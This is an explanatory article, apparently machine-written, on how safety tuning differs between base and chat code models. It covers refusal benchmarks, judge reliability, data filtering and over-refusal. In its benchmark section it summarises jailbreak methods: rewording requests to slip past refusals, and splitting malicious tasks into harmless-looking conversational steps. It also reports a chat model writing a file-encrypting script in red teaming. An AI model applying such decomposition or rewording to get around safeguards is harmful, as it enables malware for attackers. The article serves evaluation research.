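# Safety alignment in base and chat code models: what base models lack, and what happens when safety tuning is removed or transferred

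## What are base code models, chat models and safety tuning?

Code models are large language models trained to write, complete and edit computer programs. They suggest code in a programmer's editor and power assistants that turn requests in English into working scripts. Developers commonly release a code model in two versions. The base model has learned only to predict text and code, so it continues whatever it receives. The chat model, often labeled "Instruct", is the base model after further training to follow instructions in a dialogue. That training usually includes safety tuning, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or avoid harmful output.

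Both versions are often free to download. Alibaba's Qwen team released a base and an instruction-tuned version of its 80-billion-parameter coding model (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, 2026). ByteDance released both versions for a family of smaller models, along with a third version trained for long reasoning (*Seed-Coder*, 2025).

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

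P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Training adjusts the model's internal weights so that the tokens that really did come next receive high probability. The quantity that training minimises, as the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) sets out, is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −Σ log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), summed over t = 1, …, T − 1

The training loss is the sum (or average) of the negative log probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens. It would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of one, and it grows as those probabilities fall. It does not measure whether a continuation is true, useful or harmful. To generate text, software picks a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

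Most of the training text for a code model is public code. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, collected GitHub repositories in 92 programming languages, along with pull requests, commits, notebooks and web pages that mix code with explanation. Their final mixture contained 5.2 trillion tokens and was 70% code, 20% ordinary text and 10% mathematics. The model trained on it averaged 55.0 across coding, mathematics and general tests, compared with 31.3 for a model trained only on code, although the code-only model did slightly better on the coding tests. So a base code model has usually trained on a good deal of English as well.

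A recent base model may behave in some ways like a chat model even though it hasn't gone through chat training. For example, the Qwen team mixed a small amount of instruction-following data into the later part of Qwen3-Coder-Next's training, before any fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset). It also added question-and-answer pairs and recorded coding sessions that an earlier chat model had generated.

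### Filling a gap

Next-token prediction runs from left to right, which suits a programmer typing at the end of a file. Programmers more often work in the middle, with code above and below the cursor. Generating the missing code between a given beginning and end is called infilling, or fill-in-the-middle (FIM).

Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, showed that an ordinary left-to-right model can learn this if developers rearrange some of its training data. They cut a document at two random points into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, and then moved the middle to the end:

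(prefix, middle, suffix) → (prefix, suffix, middle)

A special marker token goes before each piece, and an end token follows the middle. The model then trains on the rearranged document by next-token prediction, as before. Because the suffix now comes before the middle, the model can take it into account when predicting the middle. In use, an editor supplies the prefix, the suffix and the marker that opens the middle. The model then generates code until it produces the end token, which marks the point where the new code joins the suffix.

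The model's architecture stays the same. This method works because the model still runs in one direction, so it does not fit the description in the survey cited above, which treats infilling as a matter of bidirectional attention, with prefix and suffix processed jointly. Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without the rearranged data. Rearranging half of the documents did not measurably harm ordinary left-to-right prediction. Teaching infilling afterwards, by fine-tuning, took much more computation to reach a similar level, which is a good reason to teach it to the base model from the start.

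ByteDance later put the suffix first in Seed-Coder because that order performed slightly better in its training runs. The markers also differ between model families, and a model can't use markers it wasn't trained on. *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* (2025) tested such models without markers and got the best results by placing the suffix above the prefix.

### Turning a base model into a chat model

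A base model can answer a question but may keep writing after the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat-trained model, responded to the same prompt with two sentences and stopped.

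Training a base model to be a chat model usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests, pair each with a good response, and train the base model to predict the responses. ByteDance used about 3 million such pairs for Seed-Coder's chat version, most of them written and filtered by other language models.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, so each conversation has to be turned into a single sequence. A chat template does this with a fixed set of markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Hugging Face warns that two models fine-tuned from the same base may use different markers. When a user sends a message, the software wraps it in the template and adds the marker that opens the reply. The model continues from there, and its fine-tuning makes an answer the likely continuation.

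Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then shifts the chat model towards answers with high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO is still in use. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, whose developers published a copy from each stage.

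Safety tuning uses the same methods with different examples. In supervised fine-tuning, developers can pair a request for a password-stealing program with a refusal. In preference training, they can mark a refusal as the better of two replies. They also need to pair harmless requests that look alarming, such as how to kill a process on a server, with helpful answers. Otherwise, the model may learn to refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

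The amount of safety data varies widely. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Completion to Editing*, included 100 safety examples in a fine-tuning set of about 80,000. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which covers general-purpose Portuguese models, labels 8,275 of its 28,437 preference pairs "harmful". Much of the chat training for code models has nothing to do with harm. ByteDance built about 20,000 preference pairs for Seed-Coder by running candidate programs against tests and preferring the ones that worked. This kind of training teaches a model to write correct programs, and harmful programs such as password stealers can be correct too. The label "Instruct" on a code model is therefore weak evidence of how much safety tuning it has had.

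Much of the fine-tuning of downloaded models uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices whose products are added to them. These matrices contain far fewer numbers than the model, so fine-tuning needs much less memory and people can share the result as a small separate file.

### One function in three forms

Suppose a programmer has half-written a function that sorts a list, and the cursor stands on the empty third line:

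```python
def sort_numbers(items):
    result = list(items)

    return result
```

If the editor uses plain continuation, it sends the model only the first two lines. A likely continuation is `result.sort()` and then `return result`, which leaves the file with two return lines. A base model may well then write a second function, since most files contain more than one.

With infilling, the editor sends the prefix marker, the first two lines, the suffix marker, the line `return result`, and the middle marker. The model generates `result.sort()` and the end token. The editor then inserts the new line into the gap.

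In the chat form, the programmer pastes in the code and asks the model to finish the function. The chat template wraps this message and marks the start of the reply. The reply might begin with a sentence about sorting in Python, then give the whole function, then offer a version that sorts in descending order.

If the half-written function belonged to ransomware, "I can't help with that" would be an ordinary reply in the chat form, and a safety-tuned model has trained on many replies like it in that position. In plain continuation, the same sentence would land in the middle of a Python file and cause a syntax error. The nearest equivalents are a comment in the code or no output at all, and a programmer who gets an empty suggestion cannot tell whether the model refused or had nothing to suggest. Infilling is more constrained because the output also has to lead into `return result`. It starts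 straight after the last marker with no other tokens in between, as *SynthCoder* (2025) notes of the formats it tested. Neither continuation nor infilling has a natural place for a refusal, though a model could still produce one, since it gives some probability to any sequence of tokens.

The input format can be chosen separately from the model version. Anyone running a downloaded chat model can leave out its template and give it bare code, and a chat message can also contain an infilling task. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) describes training examples in which the user's message holds a Python file with one function body removed, and the reply gives some reasoning before the missing code. A model could decline the request in that reasoning. However, Zhang and colleagues found that chat models tend to fill gaps less well than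 their base versions do.

### Three meanings of "safety"

Researchers use "safety" to mean three different properties of a code model. One is refusing malicious requests, such as a request for a program that encrypts a victim's files for ransom.

Another concerns offensive words in a program's names and comments, which people read. The Linux kernel, for example, had a helper function called `d_genocide()` until its developers renamed it in version 6.19. *Automated Harmfulness Testing for Code Large Language Models* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies 32 routine kinds of code change, such as renaming a variable, through which a user could insert a slur or a threat into a harmless program. In tests on five models, the output contained the harmful word and no warning 65.93% of the time.

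The same research group has changed how it scores refusals over offensive wording. In the 2025 study, the best outcome was a warning with no code. In *Think Before You Code*, Tan, Wang and Tan (2026) gave the top score of 4 to a response that completes the task correctly, leaves out the offensive word and warns the user. A warning with no code scores 1, the same as correct code that keeps the word without a warning. The newer scale seems more sensible for this problem, because the underlying task is harmless and the programmer still needs the function.

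The remaining sense is security. Vulnerable code has an exploitable weakness, whether or not anyone asked for it. For example, a user might request a login page, and the model might write one that puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database query, which lets an attacker rewrite the query. The request isn't malicious, so the model has no reason to refuse it. Tan, Wang and Tan explicitly distinguish this problem from the one they study. A model that always refuses to write ransomware may still produce the faulty login page, and the ability to write very secure code doesn't necessarily stop a model from writing ransomware.

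Published work does not always distinguish safety from security. The Qwen team's fine-tuning data for Qwen3-Coder-Next included in-house material chosen with "safety behaviors" in mind, and the team separately filtered candidate answers to coding questions for "security". These are probably two different properties. Zhang and colleagues distinguish them less clearly. In discussing one benchmark, they say chat models have "safety alignment" and describe base models as "vulnerable to code injection".

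## How is the safety of a code model measured?

Refusing to write malware and writing secure code are separate properties, so researchers test them separately. To measure refusal, they give a model a benchmark set of harmful prompts, and a judge (a person, a program or another language model) labels each response. From the labels they calculate a refusal rate (the share of prompts the model declined) or an attack success rate (the share for which it produced the harmful output).

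The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can fail to help without refusing. In their 2025 test of offensive wording in code, Tan and colleagues recorded whether each response contained the offensive word and whether it contained a warning. On average, 7.49% of responses left the word out and warned the user, while 25.98% had neither the word nor a warning. For Code Llama, the share with neither was 48.50%. It produced offensive code least often of the five models, but in many cases because it explained the program instead of changing it, so attack success rate alone would make it look more cautious than it was.

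Researchers tend to run several tests together. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) lists HarmBench for general harmful requests, RMCBench and MalwareBench for malicious code, XSTest for over-refusal, and HumanEval for writing working functions. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A model that refused every request would get perfect scores on HarmBench, RMCBench and MalwareBench but do terribly on XSTest and HumanEval.

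### How judges decide

The simplest way to judge a response is to search it for set phrases. *Style Over Substance* (2026) describes one such method, which marks a response as safe if it contains wording such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and as unsafe otherwise. The paper also uses language models to judge whether a response refuses and whether it contains harmful content that someone could use. The table shows how a phrase list and a judge of usable harmful content would classify five possible responses to a request for a password-stealing program.

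| Response | Phrase list | Question about usable content |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot help with that" | Safe | Safe |
| An apology, then a working program | Safe | Unsafe |
| A working program | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Advice on protecting passwords | Unsafe | Safe |
| A list of unrelated programming exercises | Unsafe | Safe |

The question about content is clearly better, but language models don't always answer it correctly. MalwareBench compared the verdicts of several models with labels from three people on 300 responses. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels about 80.3% of the time, Llama-3.3-70B about 69.3% and GPT-4o-mini about 67.3%. With error rates of about 20% or more, a difference of a few points between two tested models may come from the judge's errors. *Style Over Substance* also found that a judge's verdict can flip when only the wrapping around a response changes.

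Judges can also score one developer's models more harshly than another's. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a small language model classified responses to 100 unsafe prompts as refusing, hedging or engaging. Anthropic's models often pointed the user to support services without explicitly refusing, and the judge labeled those responses as engaging, so the models' measured refusal rate was low even though they hadn't complied.

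People disagree about safety, so an automated judge's accuracy should be compared with that of human annotators. In one study of conversations, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.51 for the median human annotator.

Evaluators can also run the code. RedCode, a benchmark for coding agents (models that write and run code over several steps), uses scripts to check what the agent did inside an isolated system. JAWS-Bench checks in turn whether the model complied, the attack succeeded, the code is valid and the code runs. Running the code shows more reliably whether it works, but it can't show whether a model that produced nothing useful was refusing the task or was unable to do it.

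### Vulnerability tests

A vulnerability test gives the model an ordinary task, such as building a login page, and checks the resulting code for exploitable weaknesses. Refusing the task would count as failing it. Some tests scan the code with fixed rules or ask a language model to look for flaws. *SeCodePLT* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that both methods are less precise than dynamic analysis, which means running the code and observing what it does.

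An empty file would pass a vulnerability scan, so better tests also check that the program works. SecurityBrief UK reports a comparison by Ilya Kabanov in which the newest models solved 83% to 95% of tasks correctly, but only 24% to 36% of the answers were both correct and free of the flaw that the task was meant to expose. A refusal benchmark would not have measured this gap. Checkmarx, a security vendor with an interest in the subject, paid for the work but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

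Some vulnerability tests also suit base models better because they include code completion. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilot?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues) combines code completion with vulnerability repair, detection and classification.

### Thirteen collections of malicious prompts

Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed the public collections of prompts for testing whether models refuse to write malicious code. In May 2026 they searched five databases and search engines, then followed up about 190 references. They included collections that targeted coding models or agents, were public or described in detail, and tested refusal of requests for malicious programs. They excluded vulnerability tests, including several that their developers call "code security" benchmarks. They found twelve collections through the search and added a thirteenth,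 ASTRA, after its lead author emailed them.

The collections range from 100 prompts in JailbreakBench to 12,662 in CySecBench. JailbreakBench covers many kinds of harm, and only about 10 of its prompts concern malware or hacking.

None of the thirteen reports Fleiss' kappa, or any similar measure of agreement between judges, for its refusal labels. Fleiss' kappa measures how far several judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

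κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of judge pairs that give an item the same label, averaged over all items, and Pₑ is the share that would match if judges assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Without such a figure, it is hard to know whether a different judge would have produced a different refusal rate. This uncertainty matters most where the labels depend on how a judge interprets the response, and less for RedCode, whose scripts check actions on a real system. Young and Moody also write that no collection reports agreement with human labels. That claim seems too strong, since their own entry on MalwareBench describes a comparison with 300 human-labeled responses.

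They decline to pool refusal rates across the collections, and for good reason. The collections differ in at least four ways that change the result:

- **Wording.** MalwareBench rewrites each of 320 plain requests in 11 ways designed to get past a refusal (known as jailbreaks). The average rejection rate was 60.93% for the plain requests and 39.92% after rewriting.
- **Number of turns.** MOCHA splits a malicious task into harmless-looking steps across a conversation. For one Qwen2.5-Coder model, this lowered the rejection rate by 54.1 percentage points.
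- **Setting.** The JAWS-Bench team found that putting a model inside a coding agent multiplied its attack success rate by about 1.6.
- **Visibility of the harm.** Scam2Prompt's 1,559 requests never mention anything malicious. A model fails if its code contains the address of a scam website.

The right response to a Scam2Prompt request is to write the program without the scam address. Refusing would turn away what looks like an ordinary programmer, which would count as over-refusal in XSTest. A refusal rate of 80% could therefore be good on MalwareBench and bad on Scam2Prompt.

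Testing two models on the same prompts with the same judge avoids most of these problems. It is the best way to compare a base model with its chat version, or a chat model before and after fine-tuning, if the judge handles both models' styles equally well.

### Requests for code and requests for knowledge

Even a collection of plain, single-turn requests can mix prompts for runnable programs, such as "Write a Python keylogger that captures keystrokes", with prompts for information, such as "Explain how keyloggers work". An attacker would still have to turn that information into a program, and a defender may need it. A model may respond very differently to the two kinds of prompt.

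Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, built a set of prompts that separates requests for code from requests for knowledge. They took 3,133 prompts from four collections and asked five language models to label each one CODE or KNOWLEDGE, giving every model the same instructions and eight worked examples. A label needed at least three of the five votes. Labels depended on the expected output rather than the verb in the request, so a request to "create" an algorithm for spreading false information counts as knowledge if the natural answer is a plan in prose. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.876.

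Within months, Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, applied the same procedure to a larger set of 6,675 prompts from eight collections. The procedure classified 4,748 as code requests and 1,923 as knowledge requests, and left four undecided. Pairs of judges agreed 90.4% of the time on average, compared with about 59% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.767.

A model's refusal rate on a benchmark can depend heavily on the mixture of code and knowledge requests. The judges classed all 473 RMCBench prompts as code requests. In AdvBench, an older and widely reused set of 520 harmful prompts, they found 123 code requests and 393 knowledge requests. A model that refuses 90% of knowledge requests and 40% of code requests would have a refusal rate of about 78% on AdvBench and 40% on RMCBench.

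The new bank also exposes a problem with kappa. All 320 MalwareBench prompts were labeled as code requests and the judges agreed 98.9% of the time, yet kappa was −0.006. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and when nearly every item has the same label, chance agreement is also close to 100%, so kappa can be near zero even when judges almost always agree. Young and Moody recommend also reporting plain agreement in such cases. The same problem would affect refusal labels for a model that almost always or almost never refuses.

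The distinction between code and knowledge looks sound, but the evidence for it is somewhat weaker than claimed. The two panels of judges agreed on 94.45% of the prompts they shared. However, Qwen3-Coder-Next appears in both panels, despite the claim that they had no model in common, so only four of the five judges were new. Both panels also worked from the same eight examples, which probably helped them agree, and neither paper compares the labels with human ones. The judges labeled prompts rather than responses, so their agreement doesn't show that anyone can reliably label a refusal.

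In the review, Young and Moody cite a study of their own in which thirteen coding models refused nearly all knowledge requests but fewer code requests. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. If the result holds, a model that seems safe when asked to explain malware might still readily write it. The study was unpublished when they cited it, and there still seems to be no published version as of early December 2026.

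Some of the gap may also reflect the topic of the requests rather than the form of the answer. According to the paper on the first prompt bank, the study takes its knowledge requests from AdvBench, which covers weapons, fraud and disinformation as well as malware. Most of the bank's code requests come from collections devoted to malware and cyberattacks, and a model may have had more training in refusing to discuss weapons than in refusing anything to do with networks. A comparison limited to AdvBench's own code requests would help separate the two explanations. Until the full study appears, the range of 4.5 to 71.8 points is best taken as a sign that the difference exists and varies a lot between models.

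### Models that don't take requests

All of this assumes that the model recognizes a request. Tan and colleagues tested only models that could process instructions. They excluded StarCoder2 because it is a code completion model and does not handle instructions well. The exclusion was reasonable for their purposes, but it limits their results to models with some training in following instructions.

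Some benchmarks may not exclude base models. MalwareBench's list of 29 models includes the StarCoder and CodeGen families, which both have base versions, but the review doesn't specify which versions the researchers tested. If they tested base models, those scores need to be interpreted differently.

A base model predicts text, so it treats the prompt "Write a program that steals saved passwords" as the opening of a document. It might continue with another programming exercise, a forum reply, or the program itself. If it continues with more exercises, it has neither refused nor produced anything harmful, but a list of refusal phrases would mark the response as unsafe. If it writes the program, the benchmark records a failure to refuse, even though the model was never trained to treat the prompt as a request, or as one it could decline.

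A working password stealer is more informative when it comes from a chat model than from a base model, because it shows that the chat model's safety tuning, if it had any, failed or didn't cover the prompt. A refusal rate of zero in a base model mostly confirms that it never had safety tuning. A low attack success rate doesn't show that a base model is safe, since it might write the program if the prompt looked more like the start of a code file.

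A fairer test gives the base model something it can continue, then compares how often it finishes malicious programs with how often it finishes harmless ones of similar difficulty. Some of the material already exists in RedCode, which includes 160 prompts that each give a function's opening line and a description of what it should do, and in JAWS-Bench, which has 100 half-written malicious files. Both papers, however, use this material to test models working as agents.

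## Why does training on code not produce refusals?

A base model given half of a malicious program will tend to finish it, just as it would finish a half-written sorting function, because it was trained to predict how real files continue. In those files, the first half of a program is nearly always followed by the rest.

### The likeliest continuation

Suppose the training data includes 1,000 files with the unfinished line `area = width *`. The next word is `height` in 900 of them, `length` in 80 and `depth` in 20. No file continues with "I can't help with that". If each word is one token, the average loss at this point is

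L = −(0.90 ln p₁ + 0.08 ln p₂ + 0.02 ln p₃)

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that the model gives to the three words. The loss is lowest, at about 0.375, when these probabilities match the frequencies in the files.

Suppose the model now assigns 10% probability to the start of a refusal and shrinks the other three probabilities in proportion, to 0.81, 0.072 and 0.018. This adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss on every correct word, so the average loss rises to about 0.480. Further training would push the refusal's probability back towards zero. Next-token prediction on code therefore makes refusals less likely, along with any other continuation that the files don't contain.

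This calculation uses the same formula whatever the program is for. If the line came from ransomware and the next one encrypted a victim's files, only the words and frequencies would change. A base model may still learn to tell malware from ordinary code, since the differences help with prediction. But the objective only rewards it for using that knowledge to continue the malware more accurately.

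Source files contain few refusals because a programmer who refuses to write malware produces no source file. Public repositories do contain malware, sometimes under a notice such as "for educational purposes only". A base model may reproduce the notice and then write the program.

Even behaviors simpler than refusing need separate training. JetBrains' *Mellum: How We Trained a Model to Excel in Code Completion* (2025) says that after pretraining, the company's first Mellum model could predict the next token in a segment of a file but hadn't learned when to stop. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* says that instruction following may not emerge reliably from natural documents, so the Qwen team mixed in instruction data early. Refusals are presumably much rarer in those documents than answered questions, so there is even less reason to expect them to emerge.

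This explanation works best for pure source code. Base models also train on web pages, some of which quote chatbots, and increasingly on instruction data. This may be why some base models occasionally refuse requests.

### Code Llama

Meta's Code Llama is old, but its developers published safety scores for both the base and chat versions. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) started from Llama 2, a general-purpose base model trained on 2 trillion tokens, of which only 80 billion were code. They trained the 7-, 13- and 34-billion-parameter versions on another 500 billion tokens, of which 85% were code, 8% text about code and 7% ordinary text.

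Meta then trained the Instruct versions of these models on about 5 billion more tokens. Much of the safety data came from dialogues Meta had collected for Llama 2 Chat. The safety data included hostile prompts paired with safe responses from Llama 2, along with prompts about risks specific to code. Code Llama learned its refusals from these examples, because it didn't start from the weights of Llama 2 Chat.

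Rozière and colleagues tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which uses statements about 13 minority groups to test for toxic output. The results for the 34-billion-parameter models were:

| Model | Truthful and informative answers | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (base) | 43.45% | 21.19% |
| Code Llama (base) | 34.64% | 17.62% |
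| Code Llama Instruct | 47.37% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 67.20% | 0.02% |

The toxicity scores fit the explanation above. Training on half a trillion tokens of mostly code changed them little. Toxic output fell somewhat in the 13- and 34-billion-parameter models and rose slightly in the smallest, from 21.25% to 22.64%. Instruction tuning on far less data reduced toxic output to 0.04% or less in all three.

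Most of the 34-billion-parameter model's gain in truthfulness, from 34.64% to 47.37%, only made up for the almost 9 points it had lost through training on code. The two smaller Instruct models still scored below the Llama 2 base models they came from, at 31.46% against 33.29% and 36.84% against 41.86%.

Neither benchmark involves writing code. A toxicity score of zero doesn't show that the model refuses, since a polite answer would also count as non-toxic. Meta tested for malicious code through red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behavior. Twenty-five employees, including specialists in malware and offensive security, took part in three exercises. The Instruct model refused to help write ransomware, but it wrote a script to encrypt every file in the user's home directory. Such a script has legitimate uses, but encrypting files is also a large part of what ransomware does.

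The researchers also compared the Instruct model's responses with those of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) on prompts that the red teamers had written to elicit malicious code. Llama 2's safety reward model tended to score Code Llama's responses as safer. This comparison probably favors Code Llama, because the scoring model came from the same project as Code Llama's safety data, and a reward model had helped select many of the examples in that data. The published tests on malicious code don't include the base version, so they can't show how much the Instruct stage changed.

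Rozière and colleagues also found that longer fine-tuning tended to make the models worse at coding, because the instruction data focused mainly on safety. They settled on a fine-tuning stage about 1% as long as the code training. They mixed in 6% code and 2% ordinary text to preserve the models' earlier abilities, and added about 14,000 programming questions with solutions that had passed automatically generated tests.

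Safety tuning doesn't always make a code model worse at coding, at least when the same stage also includes good programming examples. On HumanEval, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 33.5% to 34.8% and the 13-billion-parameter model from 36.0% to 42.7%. The 34-billion-parameter model fell from 48.8% to 41.5%, a drop that the researchers partly attribute to excessive caution.

### Recent base models and their developers' advice

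JetBrains followed much the same order for Mellum 2, a 12-billion-parameter coding model. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev et al., 2026) describes pretraining on about 10.6 trillion tokens, filtered to remove malformed, repetitive, duplicated and low-quality material, but mentions no filter for malware or toxic text. JetBrains added examples of refusals and safe responses during supervised fine-tuning, using an openly licensed safety dataset.

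After that stage, the Instruct model gave harmful responses to 8.4% of HarmBench prompts. The developers then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 260,000 prompts covering code, mathematics, tool use, instruction following, reasoning and knowledge, and the share of harmful responses rose to 23.1%. In the version trained to reason before answering, the share rose from 12.2% to 20.6%.

Kojic and colleagues link this rise to a known tendency of preference optimization to weaken refusals. That explanation doesn't fit their method very well, because their reinforcement learning rewarded answers for passing automatic checks, without using human preferences. A simpler explanation is that none of the six kinds of task gave the model a reason to refuse, and neither had pretraining. After the training, the Instruct model also complied with 81.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up slightly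 from 78.3%, as one would expect if it had become less likely to refuse prompts of any kind.

ByteDance's Seed-Coder chat model had a harmful rate of 40.0% on the same tests, almost five times that of Mellum 2 after supervised fine-tuning. Refusal can vary this much between models labeled "Instruct", although HarmBench isn't specific to malware. Kojic and colleagues ran HarmBench and XSTest only on chat models, and tested base models on 18 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

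Chat behavior can get into a model unintentionally. In early runs without examples that taught Mellum 2 its name, the model introduced itself as an assistant developed by Google, although no Google model had generated its synthetic training data. It probably learned this from public text that quotes or describes Google's chatbots. A base model could learn refusals the same way.

Developers usually describe the intended use of a downloadable model in a model card, a short document published with it. Their advice for base models is fairly consistent:

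- For Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen advises against using the base models for conversation. It suggests further training or infilling instead.
- Qwen presents Qwen3-Coder-Next-Base as a foundation for post-training and coding agents. The card lists its training stage as "Pretraining" and includes no warning about safety.
- For the first Mellum base model, JetBrains recommends code completion, research and fine-tuning. It warns of biases from public code and says users shouldn't assume that suggestions are secure.
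- The card for Mellum 2's base version, JetBrains' *Mellum2 12B A2.5B Base*, recommends it as a starting point for users' own "fine-tuning, alignment, or domain adaptation".

The last of these comes closest to telling users that safety tuning is their job. IBM was more direct in 2024, when it warned in the cards for its base Granite code models that they had not undergone any safety alignment and might produce problematic output. This warning is much more useful than a remark about insecure code, because a reader of the first Mellum card could easily conclude that vulnerabilities were the only safety problem.

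Users may also miss the advice. The Hugging Face page for Qwen3-Coder-Next-Base opens with sample code that sends the model chat messages such as "Who are you?" Someone who copies that code will get what looks like a chat session, but the model has had no safety tuning of its own.

Developers' accounts of their chat models can also be vague about refusal. The Qwen team used reinforcement learning to train a specialist model to write secure code and repair vulnerabilities, then transferred its abilities to Qwen3-Coder-Next. That training addresses code security, but the main results, which cover coding, agent tasks, general knowledge and mathematics, include no test of whether the model refuses malicious requests.

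### Filtering the training data

If harmful behavior comes from harmful text, removing that text before training might prevent it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes this practice as increasingly common among developers of leading models. Developers vary a lot in what they remove, and much of it has little to do with malicious code.

*Command A* (2025) describes a general-purpose model from Cohere. Its developers removed websites known for sexual content or child abuse material from the training data, then used a classifier to remove low-quality text and more sexual content. They taught refusal later, with examples balanced against acceptable requests and helpful answers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division between data filtering and safety training. Its developers filtered out duplicates, sexual content and personal data before training, and plan to add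 detection for individual harms. To teach safe behavior, they trained one copy of the pretrained model on safety data and another for general capability, then transferred what both had learned into the final model.

IBM scanned the training data for its 2024 Granite code models with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and removed the malware it found. A base model trained on the remaining files has less malware to learn from, so it is less likely to reproduce a known malicious program.

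Some evidence suggests that the training text affects output even without safety tuning. In Code Llama's ToxiGen tests, a Python version of StarCoder, a model trained mainly on code, produced toxic text 10.36% of the time, compared with 21.19% for the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. StarCoder had probably seen much less abusive web text, but the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

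Stronger evidence comes from biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models from scratch on data from which text related to biological threats had been removed. The models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge, and fine-tuning could not easily restore it. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, this protection withstands hostile fine-tuning better than methods that try to make a finished model forget. However, although filtering made the models less able to give dangerous answers, it did not seem to stop them from trying to comply with harmful requests or make them more inclined to refuse.

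Suppose 50 of the 1,000 files in the toy calculation were malicious and a filter removed all of them. The other 950 would still contain no refusals, so the model would still minimize its loss by giving refusals no probability. If someone later gave it the beginning of a malicious program, the model would have to continue the program using what it had learned from ordinary code.

A model may be able to learn to write many kinds of malware from ordinary code alone. A program that finds files, encrypts them and sends a key to a server uses the same functions as backup software. Knowledge about biological threats is more specialized, so removing the relevant documents can leave a gap in what a model knows. Filtering would therefore probably work less well for malicious code than it did in *Deep Ignorance*. I expect it to help most with rare techniques and least with simple programs like the home-directory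 script that Code Llama wrote.

Filters also depend on accurate labels, which are hard to get for the enormous amounts of text used in pretraining. *Beyond Data Filtering* identifies this as the main difficulty and discusses an alternative that confines harmful knowledge to particular parameters during training, so that developers can delete those parameters afterwards. One such method still worked when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples. This could make removal more reliable, but neither deleting knowledge nor filtering data teaches a model to refuse.

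Filtering out too much toxic data may make refusal harder to teach. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that models trained on less toxic data become worse at recognizing toxicity, and a model must recognize harmful requests to refuse them selectively. Developers still need to train refusals after filtering, and what they filter can make that training easier or harder.

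Another approach is to change harmful text instead of deleting it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes scoring documents for harm, then rewriting harmful ones to keep the useful information and explain the dangers. The project also added dialogues containing refusals to the pretraining data. Next-token prediction on these dialogues can teach a model to refuse, because a refusal is sometimes the correct continuation. But since these refusals appear in dialogues, they may do little to make a refusal likely in the middle of a Python file.

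## Do base models ever refuse?

Some base models refuse fairly often when the prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant. This conflicts with a common view that refusal comes entirely from later training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took that view in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, stating outright that base models don't refuse harmful requests. Another group tested the claim about three months later.

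### A hundred harmful instructions

In September 2024, the group gave 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench to three general-purpose base models and a chat version of each. The base models were Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 9 billion and LLaMA 1 with 7 billion. They refused 48% of the instructions on average, and the chat versions refused 90%.

Base models have no chat template, so the researchers had to choose a prompt format for each one. Qwen's base model worked with the template of its chat version. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense with its chat version's template, so the researchers modified the template. For LLaMA 1, they used the format of Vicuna, a chat model built on it, but removed the opening description of a helpful and polite assistant because they thought it would give the base model too much of a hint. All three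 formats still labeled the reply as coming from an assistant.

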